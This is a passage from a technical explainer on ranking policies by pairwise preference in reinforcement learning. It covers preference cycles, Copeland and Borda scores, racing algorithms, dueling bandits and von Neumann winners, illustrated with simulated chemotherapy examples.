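Cycles are also impossible if the draws are independent and stochastic dominance ranks every pair of policies, since a dominating policy is never beaten. For example, if patients face a constant monthly risk of death under each policy and a longer life is always better, the policy with the lower risk dominates because it gives a higher chance of surviving beyond any given month. The policies are then ranked from lowest monthly risk to highest.

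### Three ranked outcomes

With only three outcomes, the winning probability always produces a ranking, however the probabilities are distributed. Let w, m and b be the probabilities that π produces the worst, middle and best outcome, and w′, m′ and b′ the same for π′. Policy π wins if it produces the best outcome and π′ does not, or if it produces the middle outcome and π′ the worst. The margin is therefore

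φ(π, π′) = b(1 − b′) + mw′ − b′(1 − b) − m′w

Replacing m with 1 − b − w and m′ with 1 − b′ − w′ gives

φ(π, π′) = b − b′ + w′ − w + b′w − bw′ = (1 − w)(1 − b′) − (1 − w′)(1 − b)

So π beats π′ exactly when

(1 − w) / (1 − b) > (1 − w′) / (1 − b′)

Each side is the chance of avoiding the worst outcome divided by the chance of missing the best. A policy that always produces the best outcome has an infinite ratio and ranks first. A policy's ratio does not depend on its opponent, so cycles are impossible.

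For example, suppose patients either die, survive with a setback or recover fully. Under a cautious treatment, 10 per cent die and 30 per cent recover fully, which gives a ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Under an aggressive treatment, 20 per cent die and 40 per cent recover fully, which gives 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. The aggressive treatment wins by a margin of 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.02.

### Four ranked outcomes

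One more outcome is enough for a cycle.

| Policy | Worst | Second worst | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| G | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 2/8 |
| H | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

If each policy is an eight-faced die, any two policies have 64 equally likely pairs of faces. F beats G in 27 pairs, 9 with its second-worst outcome and 18 with its best. G beats F in 25 pairs, 15 with its second-best outcome and 10 with its best. The other 12 pairs are ties. Similarly, G beats H by 26 pairs to 24, and H beats F by 26 to 24. Counting each tie as half a win, all three winning probabilities are 33/64, or about 0.516. The four-faced dice in the previous section are another example, as their cycle also uses only the numbers 1 to 4. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* calls such cycles the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox.

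The proof for three outcomes worked because the margin is a difference of two products, with one factor from each policy. That requires scores of the form k(x, y) = f(x)g(y) − f(y)g(x). For any four outcomes a, b, c and d, scores of this form satisfy

k(a, b)k(c, d) − k(a, c)k(b, d) + k(a, d)k(b, c) = 0

If the four outcomes are ranked from best to worst, all six scores are 1, and the left side is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. So the margin can't be split this way, and no ratio can replace comparing each pair.

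### Linear and logistic judges

So far in this section, the judge's verdicts have been certain. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that each trajectory has a utility u and that the judge chooses h over h′ with probability

C(h, h′) = 1/2 + g(u(h) − u(h′))

The link function g never decreases, and g(−d) = −g(d). The judge therefore never favours a trajectory with lower utility, so trajectories cannot form a cycle. Whether policies can form one depends on the shape of g.

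If g is linear, so that g(d) = cd with a positive c, averaging over both policies gives

S(π, π′) = 1/2 + c(U(π) − U(π′))

where U is a policy's average utility. The policy with the higher average utility wins, and there are no cycles. Novoseller and colleagues use this link in their theoretical analysis. It only makes sense if no two utilities differ by more than 1/(2c), since the judge's answer probability would otherwise fall below 0 or rise above 1. With c = 0.1, the largest permitted difference is 5.

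Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give a way to tell whether a score k(x, y) for pairs of outcomes is a difference of two utilities, without knowing the utilities. It is one exactly when k(x, z) = k(x, y) + k(y, z) for all outcomes x, y and z. If this condition holds, u(x) = k(x, z₀) is a suitable utility for any fixed reference outcome z₀.

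The more common assumption is a logistic link, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

C(h, h′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(h) − u(h′))))

This doesn't rule out cycles. Suppose each of the nine outcomes has a utility equal to its rank. Comparing π₁ (2, 4, 9) with π₂ (1, 6, 8) gives utility differences of 1, −4, −6, 3, −2, −4, 8, 3 and 1. The nine answer probabilities add up to 4.525, so their average is 0.503. The table compares this judge with one who always picks the higher rank and with a linear judge.

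| Comparison | Always picks the higher rank | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ against π₂ | 0.556 | 0.503 | 0.500 |
| π₂ against π₃ | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.500 |
| π₃ against π₁ | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.500 |

The linear judge is indifferent because all three policies have an average utility of 5. The logistic curve flattens for large differences, so a big advantage counts for less than several small ones that add up to the same amount. But the cycle disappears if each rank is worth less than about 0.92 units of utility instead of 1, because π₂ then beats π₁.

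*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) uses a logistic judge but has no cycles, because it averages the utilities of each policy's runs before applying the logistic function to the difference between the averages. This ranks policies by average utility, but the resulting probability can differ from how often the judge would prefer a run of one policy to a run of the other. Suppose one policy always has a utility of 0, and another has a utility of 10 with probability 0.4 and −5 otherwise. The second policy's average is 1, so its winning probability under the paper's definition is 0.73. But a judge who compares single runs prefers the second policy's run only about 40 per cent of the time. Munos and colleagues likewise point out that maximising the utility in a Bradley–Terry model can conflict with maximising preference, even when the model describes the judge perfectly.

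### When an optimal policy is guaranteed

A Condorcet winner only has to do well in comparisons from the start of a run. Colaço Carr and colleagues (2023) instead call a policy optimal if, after every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a better distribution over trajectories from that point on. To define "better", they assume a preference relation on distributions over trajectories, where A ⪯ B means that B is at least as good as A.

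This relation has to be a total preorder. It also has to be consistent, meaning that if A ⪯ B, then for any third distribution C and any λ between 0 and 1,

λA + (1 − λ)C ⪯ λB + (1 − λ)C

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, an optimal policy exists and at least one is deterministic. The result applies to problems with finitely many actions, observations and steps, even if the next observation depends on the entire history.

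The proof works backwards from the last decision. There, the policy picks an action that leads to the best distribution. One step earlier, each action leads to a mixture of continuations, one for each observation that may follow. Suppose B₁ is at least as good as A₁ and B₂ is at least as good as A₂. Consistency makes it possible to replace one part of the mixture at a time:

λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₂ ⪯ λB₁ + (1 − λ)A₂ ⪯ λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂

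Using the best continuation after every observation therefore never makes the mixture worse. Repeating the argument leads back to the first decision.

The same reasoning gives a recursive test. A policy is optimal if, after every possible history, following it is at least as good as taking any other action once and then following it again. In the two-month tumour example, there are two histories before the first dose and eight before the second. A deterministic policy chooses one of two doses after each of these ten, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such policies. Testing a policy takes only ten comparisons, one for the alternative dose after each history. When a reward function expresses the preferences, the test reduces to the Bellman equations, the standard method for finding optimal policies in reinforcement learning.

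The conditions don't require a reward function. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a tie-breaking rule, which might rank treatments by survival rate and use average toxicity only if the survival rates are equal. No reward function can express this rule, because no reduction in toxicity can make up for even the smallest loss of survival. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) also finds that such rules can have optimal policies that depend only on the current state, provided that the preferences don't depend on the past.

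Another example is a rule that treats a particular event as an unacceptable risk. It ranks any plan that might cause the event below every plan that cannot. It ranks the risky plans only by the probability of the event, and the others by their average score. The rule is consistent, but it differs from expected reward. If one safe plan is better than another, adding a 10 per cent chance of the event to both makes them equally bad under this rule, but the first would still be better under expected reward.

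An optimal policy may need to remember the whole history. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that a policy with limited information can be optimal only if, whenever it cannot distinguish histories of the same length, a single action is optimal after all of them. In the tumour example, a policy based only on the month and the current tumour size can be optimal if the best second dose never depends on the first dose or the starting size.

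A total preorder without consistency doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. In the paper's counterexample, an agent makes two decisions, and the preference depends on how often it is expected to take a particular action. Taking that action is good if the run is certain to begin in a specific way, and bad otherwise. At the start this isn't certain, so the best plan is never to take the action. But if the run does begin that way, taking the action is then better, so no policy is optimal at both points.

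### How a late choice reverses the order of two plans

The winning probability also violates consistency. Suppose two plans differ only in a late choice, which arises with probability α. One plan then follows policy p, and the other follows policy q. If the choice does not arise, both plans follow policy r. Because the margin is linear in each distribution, the margin of the plan with p against the plan with q is

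α²φ(p, q) + α(1 − α)φ(p, r) + (1 − α)αφ(r, q) + (1 − α)²φ(r, r)

The last term is zero. Now let p, q and r be the nine-outcome policies π₁, π₂ and π₃. Since each policy in the cycle beats the next with a margin of 1/9, φ(p, q) is 1/9, while φ(p, r) and φ(r, q) are both −1/9. The total is

[α² − 2α(1 − α)] / 9 = α(3α − 2) / 9

This is negative whenever α is between 0 and 2/3. Policy π₁ beats π₂ when the choice arises, but the plan containing π₁ loses to the plan containing π₂ unless the choice is likely enough. If α = 0.5, there are four equally likely cases.

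| Plan with π₁ | Plan with π₂ | Comparison | Winning probability of the plan with π₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the choice arises | the choice arises | π₁ against π₂ | 5/9 |
| the choice arises | it does not | π₁ against π₃ | 4/9 |
| it does not | the choice arises | π₃ against π₂ | 4/9 |
| it does not | it does not | π₃ against π₃ | 1/2 |

The average is 35/72, or about 0.486. Once both runs have reached the choice, only the first row matters. Before that, either run may follow π₃ instead, and π₁ does worse than π₂ against π₃.

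The same can happen without any cycle, even with only three ranked outcomes. Suppose half of all patients recover fully without surgery and the other half develop a complication. A safe operation always leaves the patient with a setback, while a risky one leads to full recovery with probability 0.49 and death with probability 0.51. Among patients with the complication, the safe operation wins with probability 0.51. From the start, however, the plan with the safe operation has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2. The plan with the risky operation has a 0.255 chance of death and a 0.745 chance of full recovery, so its ratio is 0.745/0.255, or about 2.92. The risky plan wins with a probability of about 0.56, because the patient under the other plan often recovers fully, and a setback then loses just as surely as a death.

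Choosing the risky operation with some probability does not solve the problem. Judged from after the complication, any chance of the risky operation makes a policy worse, while judged from before it, any chance of the safe operation makes a policy worse. So no policy is optimal in the sense of Colaço Carr and colleagues, even though the winning probability gives a complete ranking at each of the two points.

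*Dynamic consistency*, a common axiom for decisions over time, excludes such reversals. In the version in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), if two plans make the same choice now and the first plan's continuation is at least as good as the second's in every state that may follow, the first plan is at least as good now. The comparison of the two surgical plans violates this axiom because the plan with the safe operation loses, even though the plans are identical for patients who recover without surgery and the safe operation is better for the others.

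The reversal does not occur if both runs share the event that decides whether the choice arises. The two middle rows of the table then disappear, and the margin becomes αφ(p, q), which has the same sign as φ(p, q). Comparing language models prompt by prompt works this way. But if later events depend on what each policy did earlier, the runs may have no event to share.

The theorem of Colaço Carr and colleagues adds little for policies compared by winning probability in independent runs, because SSB preferences that are both transitive and consistent reduce to expected utility. When verdicts are certain, the conditions hold for all distributions only if the trajectories fall into at most two ranked classes, such as success and failure. A linear judge also satisfies the conditions. Normally distributed returns don't, because a mixture of normal distributions is usually not normal. A ranking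 by means at the start therefore doesn't cover the mixtures that a late choice might create.

### A condition for policies with continuous parameters

When policies have adjustable numerical parameters, such as the weight that a dosing rule gives to tumour size, there are infinitely many policies to compare. Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that under mild conditions a random draw among them can serve as a Condorcet winner. They also propose a condition under which a single policy is enough.

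The condition applies to the probability of each transition from one state to the next, as a function of the parameters. Each of these functions must be quasiconcave, which means that its value between two points is never below the lower of its values at those points. The functions must also be "uniformly" quasiconcave, which means that for any two parameter settings, one of them gives every transition a probability at least as high as the other does.

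Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this condition "quite strong", but it means that the choice of policy cannot affect the transitions at all. In the preprint, the condition covers every event, meaning every set of possible next states. If one policy makes an event more likely, it makes the opposite event less likely, so neither policy can have probabilities at least as high for both. In the tumour example, a high dose for a small tumour raises the chance that it stays small from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowers the chance that it grows from 0.4 to 0.1, so the condition rules this difference out.

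The published version has a narrower condition, which covers only single next states and assumes that the states can be listed one by one. The result is the same because the probabilities of all next states add up to 1 under both policies. If no next state is less likely under one policy than under the other, each must be equally likely under both.

The published version also assumes that preferences depend only on the states in a trajectory, not the actions. All policies then have the same distribution over sequences of states, so every winning probability is 1/2 and every policy is a Condorcet winner. The proposition is true but only covers cases where the choice of policy makes no difference.

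The preprint does not make this assumption, and its proposition is false. Suppose there is one state and one decision, a dose from 0 to 1. Higher doses are better, except that a dose of exactly 1 is the worst. The state never changes, so the condition holds. But every dose below 1 loses to a slightly higher one, and a dose of 1 loses to every other dose, so there is no Condorcet winner.

The proof suggests a more useful condition, that the margin itself be quasiconcave. A standard result in game theory guarantees a Condorcet winner if the possible parameters form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the margin is a continuous function of both policies' parameters and quasiconcave in the first policy's parameters against every fixed opponent. For example, suppose returns are normally distributed with the same variance for every dose, and the mean rises up to a certain dose and falls after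 it. The margin against any opponent then rises and falls in the same way, so the dose with the highest mean is a Condorcet winner.

The condition can fail even in simple problems. In the earlier example with two monthly doses, the margin (1 − 2x)² is not quasiconcave, because it is lower at x = 1/2 than at x = 0 and x = 1.

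## Ranking policies by how many others they beat

Weng distinguishes three responses to preference cycles, which are assuming conditions that exclude them, ranking policies with a rule from voting theory, and choosing at random among several policies. Voting rules suit the problem because majority preferences in an election can also form a cycle. Copeland's rule ranks policies by the number of others they beat, and Borda's rule ranks them by their average winning probability. Neither can produce a cycle, but under both, the order of two policies depends on which other policies are included.

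### The Smith set and the Copeland score

Suppose we add a fourth policy, π₄, which always produces outcome 3, to the three policies of the nine-outcome cycle. Each cell gives the probability that the policy in that row wins.

| | against π₁ | against π₂ | against π₃ | against π₄ | Policies beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ (2, 4, 9) | – | 5/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 2 |
| π₂ (1, 6, 8) | 4/9 | – | 5/9 | 2/3 | 2 |
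| π₃ (3, 5, 7) | 5/9 | 4/9 | – | 5/6 | 2 |
| π₄ (always 3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | – | 0 |

No policy here is the best, but π₄ is the worst. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of policies whose members all beat every policy outside it. In this example, it consists of π₁, π₂ and π₃. No smaller set qualifies, because any set that leaves out part of the cycle contains a policy that loses to one outside the set.

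Every finite set of policies has exactly one Smith set. The whole set always qualifies, since there are no policies outside it to beat. If two sets qualify, one must contain the other. Otherwise each would have a member that the other lacks, and these two policies would have to beat each other, which is impossible. The qualifying sets are therefore nested, and the smallest one is the Smith set.

The Copeland score of a policy is the number of policies it beats. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use it because it always ranks the Smith set first, a result they take from Laslier (1997). Suppose there are K policies, m of them in the Smith set. Each member beats all K − m outsiders, so it scores at least K − m. An outsider beats no member and cannot beat itself, so it scores at most K − m − 1. In the table, each member scores at least 1 and π₄ scores 0.

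If there are no ties, the scores determine the Smith set. Any group of m policies has m(m − 1)/2 wins among themselves and at most m(K − m) against the others, and it reaches this maximum only if its members beat every policy outside the group. So the Smith set is the smallest group of top-scoring policies whose scores add up to m(m − 1)/2 + m(K − m). In the table, the required totals for one, two and three policies are 3, 5 and 6. The highest scores add up to 2, 4 and 6, so the Smith set has three members.

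With independent draws, the Copeland score also respects stochastic dominance. If π dominates π′, it has at least as high a winning probability as π′ against every opponent, so it beats every policy that π′ beats.

Ties make the Smith set less useful. In the treatment example, "always A" beats "always B", and "always C" ties with both, so the Smith set contains all three policies even though every run of "always A" is better than every run of "always B". Busa-Fekete and colleagues state that a Condorcet winner forms the Smith set by itself and has the highest Copeland score. This is true if the winner beats all the others, but their definition also allows draws, which makes "always C" a Condorcet winner with a Copeland score of 0. A common variant of the Copeland score adds half a point for each tie, which gives "always A" 1.5 points, "always C" 1 and "always B" 0.5.

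### How other candidates change the order

Adding a policy can reverse the Copeland order of two others, even if the new policy is a copy of one already in the set.

| Candidates | Score of π₁ | Score of π₂ | Score of π₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ and π₂ | 1 | 0 | – |
| π₁, π₂ and π₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π₁, π₂, π₃ and a copy of π₃ | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With only two candidates, π₁ ranks first because it beats π₂. Adding π₃ makes all three tie, because each beats one other. Adding a copy of π₃, which also loses to π₂ and beats π₁, puts π₂ first, even though π₁ still beats π₂ with probability 5/9. Near-copies have the same effect, and search methods that make small changes to good policies produce many of them.

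Adding a candidate changes the difference between two policies' scores only if one of them beats it and the other does not. Adding π₄ raises the scores of π₁, π₂ and π₃ by one each, so their order stays the same.

Any ranking method that agrees with "beats" when there are only two candidates must have this kind of dependence. Otherwise, π₁ would always rank above π₂, π₂ above π₃, and π₃ above π₁, which is the original cycle.

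### The Borda score as an expected percentile

The Borda score avoids this dependence if its reference distribution stays fixed. Let ρ be a distribution over trajectories, such as the results of past patients. The score of π is its winning probability against one trajectory drawn from ρ:

B(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) × r(h), where r(h) = Σₕ′ ρ(h′) × s(h, h′)

r(h) is the share of reference trajectories that are worse than h, plus half the share that are neither better nor worse. If every trajectory can be ranked, 100 × r(h) is the percentile of h in the reference distribution, counting ties as half. So if a policy has a Borda score of 0.7, the average percentile of its trajectories is 70. If the nine outcomes are equally common in the reference distribution, outcome x has r = (x − 0.5)/9. Policies π₁, π₂ and π₃ each score 0.5 because their average outcome is 5, and π₄ scores 0.28.

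Each policy receives one number, so the ranking has no cycles. As with any fixed opponent, ordinary planning methods can maximise this number by treating r(h) as a reward at the end of the run. The planner's state must record everything the trajectory order depends on, which in the treatment example includes the current tumour size, the current toxicity and the highest toxicity so far. A fixed reference also prevents the reversals described in the previous section. If two plans differ only in a choice that arises with probability α, the difference between their Borda scores is α times the difference between the scores of the two continuations, so its sign is the same for every α > 0.

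Which policy ranks higher depends on the reference. The earlier policy π produces B, C and death with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, while π′ produces A, B and death with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If every reference patient dies, each surviving patient scores 1 and each death scores 0.5. Policy π then scores 0.85 and π′ scores 0.80, because only survival affects the score. If every reference patient has trajectory B instead, A scores 1, B and C score 0.5, and death scores 0, so π scores 0.35 and π′ scores 0.55. If some reference patients die and the rest have trajectory B, π scores higher only if more than 80 per cent die.

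Replacing the reference with the latest winner can bring the cycle back. Among the three policies of the nine-outcome cycle, π₃ does best against π₁, π₂ does best against π₃, and π₁ does best against π₂, so a search that always picks the policy that does best against its previous choice would cycle through them forever.

Many papers use the candidate set as the reference. Some average over all K policies, and others leave out the comparison of a policy with itself. The order is the same either way, because every policy has a winning probability of 1/2 against itself. But the reference changes with the candidates, so adding a policy can change the order of the others. For example, if π₄ joins the three policies of the cycle, π₃ moves ahead of the other two because it has the highest winning probability against π₄.

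### When Copeland and Borda disagree

Suppose policy Q always produces outcome 3. Policy R produces 5 with probability 0.49 and 2 otherwise, and policy V produces 4 with probability 0.45 and 1 otherwise. Each policy's Borda score is the average of its probabilities of beating each of the other two.

| | against Q | against R | against V | Copeland score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | – | 0.51 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.53 |
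| R | 0.49 | – | 0.77 | 1 | 0.63 |
| V | 0.45 | 0.23 | – | 0 | 0.34 |

Q beats both other policies, so it is the Condorcet winner and the only member of the Smith set. But R has the higher Borda score because it loses narrowly to Q and beats V easily. The result against V seems irrelevant to someone choosing between Q and R. The Copeland score, however, treats Q's narrow win over R the same as a near-certain one. If R's chance of producing 5 rose from 0.49 to 0.51, R would overtake Q on the Copeland score, while Q's Borda score would fall by only 0.01.

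The disagreement is limited because, when the candidates are the reference, their Borda scores average 1/2. A Condorcet winner scores at least 1/2 against every other candidate, so its Borda score is never below average. A policy that loses to all the others always has a below-average Borda score.

*Top-k Selection based on Adaptive Sampling of Noisy Preferences* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2013) compared such rules on German football results. Eight teams played in every Bundesliga season from 2002 to 2012, and each pair met 20 times. Bayern München came first under Copeland's rule, Borda's rule and a rule modelled on Google's PageRank, but the order of the other teams depended on the rule.

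### The racing algorithm

Ranking policies by Copeland score requires estimating their winning probabilities, and each estimate takes many runs. Busa-Fekete and colleagues faced this problem in evolutionary policy search. In each generation, the search creates policies with slightly different parameters, keeps the best, and uses them to create the next generation. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009) had selected the best by average reward, using a racing algorithm that stops testing a candidate once its place is clear enough. The search uses only the candidates' ranking, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues could replace average rewards with comparisons of trajectories.

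Their algorithm selects κ of K policies. It may run each policy at most n_max times, and its probability of error should be at most δ. It repeats the following steps.

1. Run every policy that still appears in an undecided pair once more.
2. For each undecided pair, update the estimate Ŝ from all pairs of recorded runs and calculate the interval Ŝ ± √(ln(2K²n_max/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of runs per policy.
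3. If the whole interval lies above or below 1/2, record a win for one policy and a loss for the other.
4. Select a policy if at least K − κ others are certain to have lower Copeland scores, and discard it if at least κ others are certain to have higher ones.
5. Stop comparing two policies once the race has settled the pair or has selected or discarded both policies.

A policy with z recorded wins and o recorded losses must have a final score between z and K − 1 − o, so the algorithm can select or discard it before all comparisons are complete. The factor K²n_max appears because the algorithm may calculate up to K² intervals in each of n_max rounds. Dividing δ among these intervals keeps the probability that any of them misses the true value below δ.

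Suppose we want to select three policies in the four-policy example. Once the race has recorded π₄'s three losses, π₄'s final score must be 0, and each of the other policies has at least one win. The algorithm can then discard π₄ and select the other three without determining which of them beat which in the cycle.

The published pseudocode differs slightly from these steps. The 2014 paper swaps the conditions for selecting and discarding, so a policy with many losses could count as selected. The 2013 paper has them the right way round. The mistake would not matter in the 2014 paper's experiments, which select about half of the candidates, because the final ranking comes from the recorded wins. Both versions also require a larger lead than necessary, and neither would stop early in the four-policy example.

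### How many runs the race needs

The number of runs depends on the gap Δ between a winning probability and 1/2. If the interval contains the true value, it is certain to exclude 1/2 once its half-width is no more than Δ/2. That takes

n ≥ (2/Δ²) × ln(2K²n_max/δ)

runs of each policy. With four policies, δ = 0.05 and n_max = 20,000, the logarithm is about 16.4. The comparisons with π₄ have gaps of at least 1/6, so 1,179 runs per policy are enough. The gaps within the cycle are only 1/18, and settling them could take 10,605 runs per policy. Halving the gap always quadruples the requirement.

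Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the same formula with 1/(4Δ²) instead of 2/Δ², where Δ is a policy's smallest gap to any other. Their constant is too small. With that many runs, the half-width of the interval is √2 × Δ, so the interval would contain 1/2 even if the estimate were exactly right. The bound should be eight times as large, but they are right that the closest comparison determines how many runs are needed.

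If the race succeeds, the selected policies include the whole Smith set when it has at most κ members, and all belong to the Smith set when it has more. Selecting a single policy from the nine-outcome cycle would therefore give π₁, π₂ or π₃, but the choice among them would be arbitrary.

Selecting by Borda score can take far fewer comparisons, because only the gap between average scores at the cut-off matters. The 2013 paper's bound on the number of comparisons with each opponent contains the factor (4/gap)². In the example with Q, R and V, the two highest Borda scores differ by 0.10, so the factor is about 1,600. Finding the Copeland winner requires determining which of Q and R beats the other. Their gap Δ is only 0.01, so the factor 2/Δ² is 20,000.

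Busa-Fekete and colleagues used a racing algorithm to find the top three teams in the football data by sampling from the recorded matches. When the limit on the number of samples was large enough, the algorithm, which chooses which pairs to sample, needed about a tenth as many comparisons as sampling all pairs equally often, with similar accuracy.

### The synthetic experiments

The 2014 paper compared the preference-based race with a Hoeffding race, which selects options by their average values. Each race had to find the best five of ten options, with δ = 0.05 and at most 300 samples per option. The experiment had 1,000 repetitions at each of ten difficulty levels (k = 1 to 10). Accuracy was the share of the true top five that the race selected.

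In the first scenario, the values were normally distributed, with means drawn between 0 and k/2 and variances between 0 and 1. In the second, described in the previous section, each option had a fixed value, here drawn between 0 and k/10, and an even chance of an extra 1. The preference-based race used considerably fewer samples, with equal or better accuracy in most cases. Accuracy ranged from about 92 to 100 per cent in the first scenario and from about 75 to 100 per cent in the second.

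The comparison in the first scenario favours the preference-based race. The Hoeffding race requires a known range of possible values, but normal distributions are unbounded, so the experimenters assumed a range of 8. With 300 samples, even a single 95 per cent interval for an average would then extend 0.63 in each direction. At the hardest level, all the true means lie within 0.5 of each other, so the Hoeffding race could hardly separate them. The preference-based race avoids this problem because winning probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

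In the second scenario, the preference-based race used about the same number of samples at every level of difficulty. The option with the higher fixed value loses only if its opponent gets the extra 1 and it doesn't, so it wins with probability 3/4 however small the difference between the fixed values. The Hoeffding race is easier when the differences are larger.

### The cancer-treatment experiments

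Busa-Fekete and colleagues then applied the race in a policy search for the simulated chemotherapy. They used the order that puts survival first and otherwise compares toxicity and tumour size. In each generation, the race selected three of seven candidate policies. Each policy had two adjustable parameters, the weights of tumour size and toxicity in an S-shaped formula for the dose.

The experimenters compared the method with a version of the same evolutionary search that used average reward, with the reward-based learning method SARSA, and with the preference-based policy iteration of Fürnkranz and colleagues. They also compared it with random doses and constant doses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Each learning method trained on 10,000 simulated courses of treatment, and the resulting policy treated 300 virtual patients. The experimenters repeated this process 100 times. They tuned the settings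 of the reward-based evolutionary search and reused them for the preference-based one.

| | Original death rates | Lower death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Values of c₀, c₁ and c₂ | −4, 1, 1 | −8, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Range of the survival graph | 0 to 20% | 15 to 45% |
| Survival | Both preference-based methods led during the first 4,000 training courses | Both preference-based methods had the highest survival |
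| Cumulative reward | SARSA learned fastest and ended level with other methods; preference-based policy iteration did worse than the other learning methods | Both preference-based methods did only as well as constant and random doses |
| Toxicity and final tumour size | No other method was better on both than the preference-based evolutionary search | The same |

The constants set the death rate exp(c₀ + c₁Y + c₂X), where Y is the tumour size and X is the toxicity. The experimenters added the second setting because the high death rate in the first left too many pairs of trajectories incomparable.

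They concluded from the second setting that the reward "cannot truly express the real objective". The results do show that higher survival does not always come with higher reward. But the experiment did not test a penalty for death larger than 60 points, which might have raised survival under the reward-based methods too.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the race's guarantees, because the race could hardly ever settle a comparison. It began with at most three runs per policy and never allowed more than 100. With seven policies, 100 runs and the chosen δ of 0.2, the estimated winning probability must reach about 0.73 before the algorithm records a win. But if no policy saves more than 20 per cent of patients, no winning probability can exceed 0.6, because a policy can win only when its patient survives. Even with a survival rate of 45 per cent, the limit is 0.725.

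The pseudocode ranks policies by their recorded wins, so all seven would tie if there were none. The 2013 version ranks them by the estimates, which works even without recorded wins. The good results may therefore show that estimated winning probabilities can help guide a search, but not that the race found the best three candidates with high confidence. The theory also covers only one generation, so it does not rule out a search that moves from π₁ to π₃ to π₂ and back to π₁ as the candidates change.

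### Later work on Copeland and Borda winners

Most later research concerns dueling bandits, a simpler problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins, and its choices have no later consequences. *PAC Rank Elicitation through Adaptive Sampling of Stochastic Pairwise Preferences* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and Hüllermeier) extended the aim from finding the top few options to producing a complete ranking that is, with high probability, close to the Copeland ranking. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) lists algorithms for finding Copeland winners, Borda winners and the Smith set, also called the top cycle.

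Many of these algorithms try to keep regret low, where regret is the total loss from using worse options while learning. For Borda winners, regret typically grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, because estimating a Borda score requires comparisons with a representative range of opponents, including poor ones. If the learner uses m rounds for these comparisons, they add regret proportional to m. The resulting estimates have errors of about 1/√m, which add about T/√m to the regret over the remaining rounds. The total is lowest when m is proportional to T^(2/3). *GL-LowPopArt* (2025) uses this approach for options described by numerical features, with an exploration phase whose length grows as T^(2/3).

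By contrast, Pacchiano and colleagues assume that a hidden score determines the preferences, which lets them prove a regret bound that grows roughly as √T for policies compared through trajectories. Ignoring constants, regret after a million rounds would be 1,000 under √T and 10,000 under T^(2/3).

*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies how many comparisons it takes to find a Condorcet winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers comparisons among several options at once, with either a Condorcet or a Borda winner as the goal. Its algorithms have regret guarantees both when preferences are stable and when they change arbitrarily.

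Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, reintroduce Borda scores to problems with several steps. At each state, the learner shows a pair of options, observes which one wins, and moves to a next state that may depend on the pair. For example, the items a website recommends can affect what the user looks for next. The loss at each step is computed from the two options' Borda scores, which are their probabilities of beating a uniformly random option at that state. A policy's total loss is an average over the states it visits and the pairs it shows, so standard methods can minimise it even if the preferences are cyclic.

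With H steps, S states, K options and T runs, the best possible regret is proportional to (H³SK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. If the choice of pair did not affect the next state, the regret would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), so with eight steps it would be half as large. The difference arises because an informative comparison can also lead to worse states for the rest of the run.

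These comparisons are between options at one state, not between whole trajectories, and Tsuchiya and colleagues note that neither problem reduces directly to the other. A policy with good Borda scores at every step does not necessarily produce the trajectory a judge would prefer overall. Tsuchiya and colleagues leave the search for Condorcet winners in this setting to future work.

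## Randomised policies that no policy beats

Whichever policy a ranking rule selects from a cycle, another policy in the cycle beats it. A random draw can avoid this. In the nine-outcome cycle, suppose one draw at the start selects π₁, π₂ or π₃ with probability 1/3 each, and the selected policy then runs as usual. Against π₁, this mixture has a winning probability of

1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 4/9 + 1/3 × 5/9 = 1/2

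where the three terms are for drawing π₁, π₂ and π₃. The result is the same against π₂ and π₃. No policy in the cycle beats the mixture, although the mixture beats none of them either.

A von Neumann winner is a randomised choice among policies that has a winning probability of at least 1/2 against every policy in the set. Every finite set of policies has one, however many cycles it contains.

### Why one always exists

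In a two-player game, each player secretly picks a policy. Both policies run once, independently, and the player with the better trajectory wins a point from the other. If the players pick π and π′, the first gains φ(π, π′) points on average and the second loses the same amount. The players may also pick at random. Since the margin is linear, a player who uses a mixture p against a mixture q gains φ(p, q) points on average.

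John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to all such games with finitely many policies:

maxₚ min_q φ(p, q) = min_q maxₚ φ(p, q)

On the left, the first player announces a mixture and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player announces first. The theorem shows that announcing first is no disadvantage if the mixture is well chosen.

Let v be the value of both sides. Because φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), the right side equals −max_q minₚ φ(q, p), which is the negative of the left side with p and q swapped. Therefore v = −v, so v = 0. The mixture that achieves the maximum on the left then has a margin of at least 0 against every q, which makes it a von Neumann winner.

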